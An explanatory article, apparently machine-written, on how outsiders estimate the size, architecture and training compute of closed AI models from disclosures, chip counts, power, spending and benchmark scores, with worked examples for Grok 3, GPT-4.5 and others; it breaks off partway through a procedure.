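# How outsiders estimate the size, architecture and training compute of closed AI models

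## What developers withhold and what an outsider can try to estimate

The developer of a closed AI model lets people use it through a website or a programming interface (an API) but keeps its weights, the numbers set during training, private. Developers of the leading closed models usually also withhold how large their models are, how they built them and how much computation they used to train them. Outsiders try to estimate these from indirect evidence such as chip counts, test scores, response speed and leaks.

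Developers began withholding these details fairly recently. In 2020, OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute" or the construction of the dataset, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The report does graph prediction error against training compute for GPT-4 and smaller models, but it sets GPT-4's compute to 1. Readers can see what fraction of GPT-4's compute each smaller model used, but not the absolute amount for any model. Google also withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model in 2023. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes Google's report as saying that these details "are withheld from external publication".

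Regulators need the missing numbers because some laws attach duties to models trained above a set amount of compute. Researchers use them to track and forecast progress, and investors and rivals use them to judge costs. Some analysts sell their estimates. LifeArchitect.ai, for example, offers its parameter count for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only to "Institutional clients", according to its page *GPT 6*.

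### What developers disclose in 2026

OpenAI now publishes a long safety document, called a system card, with each major model. The "Model Data and Training" section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes general remarks about diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but doesn't give the model's size, architecture or training compute. OpenAI disclosed a little more in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form it filled in under the EU's AI Act. There it ticked the box for "More than 10 trillion tokens" of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. This is the highest of three brackets, so it gives a minimum but no maximum.

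Executives have disclosed more than the documents have. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI said Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at a site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*. These facts are useful, but an outsider also needs to know how long the chips ran to estimate the training compute.

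Anthropic discloses about as little. The training section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the kinds of data used, the company's web crawler and the models' knowledge cutoff, but gives no figure for size or compute. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed for the preceding model, Claude Fable 5.

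Google discloses some qualitative facts about its Gemini models. It has confirmed that the Gemini 2.5 models are mixtures of experts, a design explained below. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names the company's own TPU chips as the training hardware, but not how many were used or for how long. The architecture entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) model card only refers the reader back to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Yet Google publishes full figures for Gemma, its family of downloadable models. NVIDIA's (2026) catalogue entry for one version of Gemma 4 lists the total size, the active size, the number of layers and the number of experts. Google therefore withholds details for some products and not others, and a closed Gemini model may well share design choices with a Gemma model whose figures are public.

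xAI, the maker of Grok, has also gone both ways. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, and with them the size of 314 billion parameters, but its 2025 model card for Grok 4 contains no parameter count.

Microsoft is the main exception among large American developers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) gives the model's size, its layer count, the amount of training text, and the number and type of chips used to train it. The other full figures come mostly from developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For example, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model trained on AMD chips, with 16 billion parameters in total and 2.8 billion in use for each token.

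Even open-weight developers often leave out compute. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Thirty-seven releases adequately disclosed the amount of data. Only two met the criterion for the compute of the final training run, though some of the others gave chip-hours or budgets without enough detail to meet it. Disclosure has also declined in some model families. DeepSeek's releases went from meeting 6 criteria to 3, and Microsoft's small Phi models fell from a peak of 9 to 3. Outsiders can still calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of training text. They can find the size by counting the weights in a download, but they have to trust the developer's figure for the amount of text.

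### Parameters, layers and experts

A language model turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The length of the vector is the hidden dimension, or width. The model's parameters are the weights by which the layers multiply these vectors, and training adjusts them. In a typical layer, an attention block first mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model generates its next token based on those scores. Microsoft AI's MAI-Base-1, the base of MAI-Thinking-1, has 78 layers, a hidden dimension of 6,656 and a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens.

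In a dense model, every token passes through all the layers' weights. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that a mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the feed-forward block with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and adds a small gating function that sends each token to a few of them. An MoE model therefore has both a total parameter count, which covers all the weights the operator must hold in memory, and an active parameter count, which covers only the weights that process a given token. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open-weight example, has 47B (billion) total and about 13B active parameters. MAI-Base-1, whose gating function picks 8 of 512 experts, has 962B total and 34.7B active parameters.

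The appendix of *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has the full accounting for one MoE model, and it shows where the two sizes come from. The model has a hidden dimension of 2,688 and 23 MoE layers. Each of these layers contains 128 experts and one larger shared expert that every token uses. An ordinary expert consists of two matrices of 2,688 × 1,856, which makes 9,977,856 weights, and the shared expert has 19,955,712. The gating function picks six ordinary experts per token, so the expert weights come to:

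- Total: (128 × 9,977,856 + 19,955,712) × 23 ≈ 29.83B
- Active: (6 × 9,977,856 + 19,955,712) × 23 ≈ 1.84B

Attention, embeddings and the other parts bring the model to 31.75B total parameters and 3.31B active ones. Experts therefore make up 94% of the whole model but only 55% of the active part, and a designer can double the number of experts while the active size barely changes. The active figure also depends on whether it includes the input embedding, a table from which the model looks up each token's starting vector. NVIDIA's figure of 3.31B leaves the table out, and including it gives 3.75B, 13% more. That difference is small by the standards of this subject, but it shows that even published figures for open models do not always include the same parameters.

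### The formula for training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and the unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed.) For language models a short formula gives it to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeated text each time. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, explains the reasoning on its methods page, *Estimation*.

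A layer that turns a vector of length n into a vector of length m holds n × m weights. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by one number and adds the result to a running sum, so each weight requires two operations. In a model with N weights, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about 4N, because each layer requires two calculations as large as the forward one. One finds the effect of the layer's weights on the error, and the other finds the effect of its inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own calculations. Together the two passes take about 6N operations per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND.

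For an MoE model, N is the number of active parameters, since experts that the gating function doesn't select do no arithmetic for that token. The input embedding lookup also requires no multiplication, which is a good reason to leave that table out of the count. The formula also omits the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. This part takes more compute as the text gets longer, so the formula somewhat underestimates the compute used to train on very long documents.

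Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B makes a convenient example. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), it has 30.5B total and 3.3B active parameters, and Alibaba pretrained the Qwen3 models on about 36T (trillion) tokens. If this model saw all of that text, then

C ≈ 6 × (3.3 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

Someone who put in the total size by mistake would get 6.6 × 10²⁴, about nine times too much.

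Epoch AI prefers this kind of count to a chip-based one whenever the inputs are available, because a chip-based estimate usually requires guessing what fraction of the hardware's peak speed the run achieved. For a closed model, neither the parameter count N nor the number of training tokens D is public. OpenAI's EU form lists Astra's D for text only as above 10T and omits N. Outsiders must then estimate the training compute C another way, or estimate N and guess D from what comparable developers do.

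### Which number an estimate is for

Reports about closed models often leave unclear which of several quantities a figure for "size" or "training compute" refers to. These quantities can differ by more than the error of the estimation methods.

The distinction between total and active size causes the most trouble. For MAI-Base-1, with 33.55T tokens of training text, the formula gives 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the active size and 1.9 × 10²⁶ from the total, which is 28 times as much. A rumour that a model "has a trillion parameters" is almost useless for calculating compute without the active share. The methods in later sections also differ in which size they help estimate. Response speed, for instance, depends heavily on active parameters, while the memory needed to host a model depends on the total.

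A developer also uses compute for work other than the final training run. Microsoft AI describes a "ladder" of research models, from 365M (million) to 35.6B active parameters, on which it tests design changes. It trains most of the models that test the architecture on 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. At the lower figure, a ladder model with 21.7B active parameters would take about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula, or 4% of the main run. That is modest for a single experiment, but the company runs its tests at several sizes and repeats the process with each improved design. An estimate based on a company's total spending on chips includes all this work, plus failed runs, and will overstate the compute of the released model unless the estimator subtracts them.

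Reinforcement learning after pretraining uses additional compute, which the formula leaves out if it counts only pretraining tokens. The model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it on how well they scored. Generating an attempt requires only forward passes, at about 2N operations per token, while training on one takes about 6N, so a developer can use a lot of compute on attempts that teach the model little. Microsoft AI ran this stage for thousands of steps, trained three specialist models for science reasoning, coding and helpfulness, and then combined them into one. Databases differ in how they count this compute. Epoch AI's main figure covers pretraining, including that of any model the developer built on, and a separate column records fine-tuning.

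Product names and models do not always correspond one to one. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025 as a system in which a router sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and its system card refers to "the GPT-5 models". GPT-5 therefore has no single parameter count, and a speed test may measure different models on different requests. Two product names can also refer to the same underlying model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with extra parallel computation for each answer, so its higher price and better scores are not evidence of a larger model. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards.

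### Errors as factors

Outsiders were trying to guess GPT-4's size within weeks of its release. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) took the unlabelled graph in OpenAI's report, applied a published rule relating a model's prediction error to its size, and estimated about 17T parameters. That figure was hard to believe because a model that large would have needed about 28T tokens of text, roughly 60 times what was available when OpenAI trained GPT-3. The paper also estimated an underlying model of about 1.1T parameters, assuming GPT-4 was a mixture of experts.

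The two guesses differ by a factor of 15. The higher guess would be about 1,450% too high if the truth were 1.1T, and the lower guess would be 94% too low if the truth were 17T. Both errors are the same factor, but percentages make low guesses look better than high ones because an underestimate can never exceed 100%. People in the field therefore state errors as factors. An estimate "within 3×" lies between a third of the true value and three times it.

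Expressing errors as factors also suits the arithmetic, because compute is a product and errors in a product multiply. If N and D are both double their true values, C is four times its true value. Usually the errors will partly cancel. If two inputs are independent and each is within a factor of 3 of its true value 90% of the time, their product is within a factor of about 4.7 of its true value 90% of the time, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This calculation doesn't apply to inputs that share an assumption, because their errors aren't independent.

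Epoch AI gives the entries in its database one of three confidence grades. Each grade stands for a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten.

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3× | The developer reports the figure, or only the share of peak chip speed is missing |
| Likely | ±10× | An important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format used in training |
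| Speculative | ±31× | The estimate rests mostly on plausible ranges for unreported training time and hardware |

Each step is half an order of magnitude, so the last figure is 31 (10 to the power 1.5). A Speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP is compatible with anything from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶, nearly a thousandfold range. Epoch AI gives each model one grade for its compute, parameter count and dataset size together, based on the least certain of those it has recorded. A model with a well-founded parameter count can therefore get a poor grade because its compute figure is a guess. Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative because it depends on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the length of the training run.

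## Estimating training compute from chips, time, power and spending

When a developer withholds both a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, an outsider can still estimate training compute from the hardware. Chips have published top speeds, and a training run is a number of chips working for a number of days. The formula is:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's figure for the most arithmetic a chip can do in a second. Chips in a large run don't sustain that speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The formula therefore includes utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieved, which Epoch AI puts at 30–50% for most large runs.

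Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where a V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for one day. It did not give the number format, meaning how many bits the chips used to store each number, and chips calculate faster with fewer bits. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits because a large company trained the model in 2020. In that format a V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation and 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is:

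2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B allows a check on the method, because its compute can also be calculated from its size and the amount of training text. R&D World gives its training time as roughly 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Assuming 40% utilisation, that gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI calculates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from parameters and tokens, so the hardware estimate would be only 16% too high. The method is therefore accurate when the developer publishes chip-hours, but developers of closed models rarely do.

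### A worked example: Grok 3

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put above 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI did not publish the training compute, but its owner, Elon Musk, posted that pretraining used "10X more compute than Grok 2", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. The article infers from the timing that xAI used Colossus, its cluster of some 100,000 H100s. R&D World cites a reported figure of about 200 million GPU-hours, which is about 83 days on 100,000 chips.

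The run could have been longer, up to about 120 days, because xAI finished the 100,000-chip cluster in early September 2024 and Musk announced the end of pretraining in early January 2025. That would be 288 million GPU-hours if every chip ran throughout.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 200 million | Press report; the upper limit comes from the dates | 200–288 million |
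| Peak speed | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | H100 specification, assuming 16-bit numbers | Higher with 8-bit numbers |
| Utilisation | 40% | Assumed from other large runs | 30–50% |

The central values give 200 million × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using all the low values gives 2.1 × 10²⁶, and using all the high values gives 5.1 × 10²⁶.

Epoch AI's central estimate is higher, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach it in 200 million GPU-hours of 16-bit arithmetic, xAI would have needed 65% utilisation, well above the usual range. A run of nearly 120 days would need only 45%. Musk's statements don't settle which estimate is right. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his multiple of ten would give 3.0 × 10²⁶, close to the estimate above. He has also used a multiple of 15, which would give 4.5 × 10²⁶. But R&D World reports that multiple as a comparison between Colossus and xAI's previous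 supercomputer, which doesn't necessarily mean that the training run was also 15 times as large.

I would not put much weight on the agreement between the multiples and the chip count, because the Grok 2 figure also rests partly on statements from xAI and Musk. Still, every combination of inputs in the table puts Grok 3 above 10²⁶ FLOP, so an outsider can be fairly confident that it passed that threshold, though much less confident about how much compute it used.

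Estimates can also be wrong if they use a chip count from the wrong date. xAI soon doubled Colossus to about 200,000 GPUs, but the second half arrived too late for most of Grok 3's pretraining. Using the later count for the whole run would give twice the correct compute.

An error in the Grok 3 estimate also affects the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI started from Grok 3's resources and made assumptions about how much xAI scaled up, which gave an estimate of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4. It warns that xAI's statements on the subject "are often vague".

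### Chip sales, satellite images and power

Most developers say less about their clusters than Musk does, so outsiders look for other records of how many chips a company has, such as manufacturers' sales. Epoch AI's database of chip sales, listed in *The finances of AI*, draws on financial reports and company disclosures. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. That figure limits how much TPU capacity all users together could have added, but it doesn't show how much Google uses itself, because Google also rents TPUs to other companies.

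Data centres provide more local evidence. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track their location, power capacity and construction timelines. It estimates that the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity and computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. This coverage is far from complete, and a related Epoch AI dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers only 10–20% of existing capacity. The paper also warns that a machine's location does not reveal its user, since many machines are available remotely through cloud services.

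An outsider who knows a site's power capacity can convert it to chips. Epoch AI uses this formula:

Power = PUE × server overhead × power per chip × chips

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power of the whole facility divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Most of the difference goes to cooling. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.08 for 2025. Server overhead accounts for the processors, networking and other parts around the AI chips. Epoch AI derives its value of 1.82 from an Nvidia server that draws 10.2 kilowatts, of which its eight H100s use 5.6. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so each one requires 1.08 × 1.82 × 700 ≈ 1,376 watts of facility capacity, almost twice its own draw.

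OpenAI has disclosed that it had about 0.6 GW of power at the end of 2024. Dividing by 1,376 watts per H100 gives about 436,000 H100s, which is within 13% of Epoch AI's estimate for the same date. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that estimate at 386,000 H100-equivalents. For the 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported a year later, the conversion gives 1.38 million, below Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). OpenAI's power had roughly tripled while its estimated computing power had more than quadrupled, presumably because it had added newer chips that do more computation per watt.

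The overhead factors are uncertain. For Grok 4, Epoch AI used a server overhead of 2.03 and a PUE of 1.2, which together give 1,705 watts per H100 and would reduce the 2024 chip count for OpenAI to 352,000. Epoch also assumed that average draw during training was about three-quarters of the peak, and from these assumptions estimated that Grok 4 used about 310 gigawatt-hours. Estimates based on electricity consumed, rather than on power capacity, therefore need a lower wattage per chip.

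These errors are small for this kind of estimate. The larger problem is that OpenAI's 1.9 GW covers everything the company does. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference, which is running models for users. For Google DeepMind, even the total is poorly known. The estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

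### Cost statements and financial filings

If an outsider knows what a run cost and what chips rent for, dividing one by the other gives chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this relation to convert compute into dollars. Turned round, it converts dollars into compute:

C = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

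The formula works best when a developer states the cost of a single run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $30 million, the run used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's estimate from the model's test scores is 3.6 × 10²⁵, less than twice as much. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ from Anthropic's similar remark about "a few tens of millions of dollars". The upper end is about nine times the lower, mainly because the remark is so imprecise.

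Company accounts are more exact about money, but they cover much more than one run. Denain and Wu had hoped that share offerings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would supply reliable data on compute spending, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026. The figures that analysts and journalists have taken from its filings are amounts of money:

- Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).
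- The same expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). This included $5 billion of short-term compute commitments, at prices well above those of multi-year contracts.
- Purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030.

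These numbers can be used to estimate Anthropic's total capacity. If Anthropic paid $2 per H100-hour for everything, $9.9 billion would rent about 2.2 million H100s for the whole quarter. It would rent 3.0 million at $1.50 and 1.5 million at $3. The short-term premium and any spending on infrastructure other than chips both suggest a count nearer the lower end of that range. The total includes the chips that answer customers' requests, so it is only an upper limit on the capacity used for training.

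Dates also matter when spending grows this fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) compares the third-quarter figure, close to $40 billion at an annual rate, with $433 million for all of 2023. An outsider who applied the third-quarter rate to a model trained in the spring would badly overestimate the compute Anthropic had at the time. The commitments are for future capacity, so they don't help with estimates for existing models. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, which could make rental prices a poorer guide to its costs.

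Suppliers' filings can fill some gaps. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the newsletter author capefearadvisors notes that SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement to sell Anthropic capacity for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Google and Amazon have larger deals with Anthropic, but their filings include them only in broader totals. At $2 per GPU-hour, the SpaceX payments would rent about 860,000 H100s, but Martin Cid Magazine points out that the prospectus does not state how many GPUs Anthropic rents. The hourly price is also unknown, so an outsider cannot determine the number of GPUs from the monthly payment alone.

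### Most research spending does not train released models

Even R&D spending alone is a poor guide to the compute of a released model. Epoch AI examined press reports that OpenAI's 2024 spending included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for "research compute amortized over multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that the research cost was amortised, or spread in the accounts, over two years. On that assumption, OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research compute costs in 2024, bringing its total for R&D compute to $5 billion. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo.

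Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's training cluster than about the FLOP used to train it. Its 10th to 90th percentile ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. It based the chip count on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate.

Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the chip count and duration ranges gives about 185 million H100-hours, which would cost around $390 million at the midpoint price. With 16-bit numbers and the midpoint of 30–50% utilisation, those hours provide about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the errors in chip count, duration and utilisation are independent, the 80% range is roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

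Satellite images of the Goodyear site alone could miss some of the chips used to train GPT-4.5, because OpenAI trained the model across several clusters. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster".

The final runs together came to about 9.6% of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI did not release. The percentage is rough because the spending figures come from documents that were meant for investors and included projections for the last quarter of 2024. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years instead of two, the share would fall to about 7%. At $2 per H100-hour, someone who assumed that the whole $5 billion trained GPT-4.5 would get 2.5 billion H100-hours, about 14 times the estimate above.

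Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Both publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the cost of their final training runs separately. Denain and Wu matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, because developers pay for training before they release the model.

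| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share is 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes research on those models.

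The percentages are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between jobs and after failures. Three companies are too few to give a reliable rule for others. I would use 10–20% as a starting guess for a lab whose R&D spending is known, then divide the result among all the models it released in the period.

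### Why GPT-5 may have used less compute than GPT-4.5

A company's spending on compute can rise while the compute used to train its flagship model falls. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, but concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5.

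Post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, explains this. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training.

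That explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that doing so would have required more experiments and post-training data, and that OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, with Anthropic's models beating its own at coding. Epoch AI inferred these motives, and it had no figure from OpenAI for either model.

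Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining if OpenAI had kept to its earlier rate of growth. A run that size needs at least 200,000 GPUs, and OpenAI had about 500,000 in early 2025, so an outsider who extended the trend and checked it against the number of chips would not have noticed that OpenAI had departed from it.

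The comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI notes that a developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used for the larger one. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI later said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run to date, which is consistent with the forecast.

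### How much error each input adds

Some inputs can distort an estimate much more than others. The table below ranks them, using the ranges from the cases above.

| Input | Typical error, as a factor either way |
|---|---|
| Share of the company's chips or budget that one run used | 10× or more from company totals; about 1.6× when the cluster is known |
| Run length | About 1.4× with good evidence, as for GPT-4.5; 2× or more from release dates alone |
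| Reinforcement learning | Up to about 2× if it takes half the chip-time |
| Number format | About 1.5× for recent models; up to 4× for some older ones |
| Utilisation in pretraining | About 1.3× |

Utilisation is usually the least important unknown, though it is the most discussed. If it is the only unknown, Epoch AI still gives the estimate its best confidence grade. The number format can matter more. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical model whose developers reported the chip and the training time but not the format. The estimate could change by a factor of four depending on the format. For recent models, the main uncertainty about format is usually whether the developer used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Denain and Wu raise the assumed peak speed by about half for the one model in their sample trained with 8-bit numbers.

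Reinforcement learning is harder to account for, because chips achieve much lower utilisation while generating attempts than while training on them. Denain and Wu put this utilisation at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which suggests that nobody outside the labs knows the figure well. If a developer used half its chip-time for reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation and the other half for pretraining at 40%, an outsider who assumed 40% throughout would overestimate the total compute by a factor of 1.8.

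The share of a company's chips used to train the model is the input most worth checking. An estimate that starts from a named cluster and known dates can be accurate to within a factor of about two. One that starts from a company's total chips, power or spending requires a guess about what fraction went into one model. That fraction can be small, since all of OpenAI's released models together took only a tenth of its R&D budget in 2024.

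### Models for which Epoch AI gives no figure

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It gives no number for several of them because it lacks the hardware details for a direct estimate and doesn't trust the alternative, inferring compute from test scores.

- **OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro** use extra computation when they answer, which raises their scores without any increase in training compute.
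- **Gemini 2.0 Pro** came out later than the models Epoch AI would have compared it with. Developers had since learned to get better scores from the same compute, so an estimate would probably be too high.
- **GPT-4.1** is on the list because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by the time of its release. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that it passed the threshold, but not of how far.
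- **The video models Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3** have no standard tests that would allow a comparison.

Epoch AI also names 22 models that it thinks fell below 10²⁵ FLOP but cannot confidently rule out.

That list stops in mid-2025, and the newer flagships are no easier to estimate. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, so it has apparently published no larger figure for any 2026 model. Larger runs may still have taken place. The Grace Blackwell chips behind GPT-6 Astra each have a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would pass Grok 4's total in 58 days. A 90-day run would come to 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a 150-day run to 1.3 × 10²⁷, but OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted.

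## Estimating compute or size from test scores and training loss

Models trained with more compute generally score better on tests, and anyone with API access can measure a closed model's scores. An outsider can then look for the closest match among the scores of models of known size or compute, called the calibration set. This works only if the closed model's developer got about as much performance from each FLOP as the developers of the calibration models did.

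### Matching OpenAI's API models in 2021

An early attempt to estimate model size was relatively easy because OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the sizes and test scores of eight models. OpenAI then sold access to four models called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci without stating their sizes. In 2021 Leo Gao of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, tested all four and looked for the closest scores in the paper.

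| API model | Closest GPT-3 model | LAMBADA (API / paper) | HellaSwag (API / paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350M | 51.6% / 54.3% | 43.4% / 43.6% |
| Babbage | 1.3B | 62.4% / 63.6% | 54.5% / 54.7% |
| Curie | 6.7B | 68.5% / 70.3% | 68.5% / 67.4% |
| Davinci | 175B | 74.8% / 76.2% | 78.1% / 78.9% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a text. HellaSwag separated the sizes well. Babbage's score was 0.2 points from the 1.3B model's, while the next smaller and larger models scored 51.0% and 62.8%. Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, didn't help identify Ada's size because the two smallest GPT-3 models both scored about 52%, barely better than guessing. Gao called the overall match "pretty suggestive" but not ironclad, because OpenAI had probably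 fine-tuned the API models.

Carlini and colleagues confirmed two of the four matches in 2024, when they recovered the hidden dimensions, or widths, of ada and babbage from the API's numerical outputs. These were 1,024 and 2,048, matching the 350M and 1.3B models in the GPT-3 paper. The neighbouring sizes had widths of 768, 1,536 and 2,560, so a match that was off by one size would have shown up. Parameter count also depends on the number of layers, but a model whose width and scores both match is very probably the one in the paper.

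Gao only had to choose among eight candidate models. The same developer had trained them all on similar data with similar methods, so they differed almost only in size. Developers of today's closed models don't publish such a family for comparison.

### Epoch AI's procedure

Epoch AI uses the same idea to estimate training compute, with calibration models from many developers. It calls the result an imputed value. The procedure is roughly as follows:

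1. Collect models of known training compute, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron 4, and their scores on many benchmarks (standard tests).
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores as a function of compute.
3. Use the curve in reverse, to find the compute at which it reaches the closed model's score.
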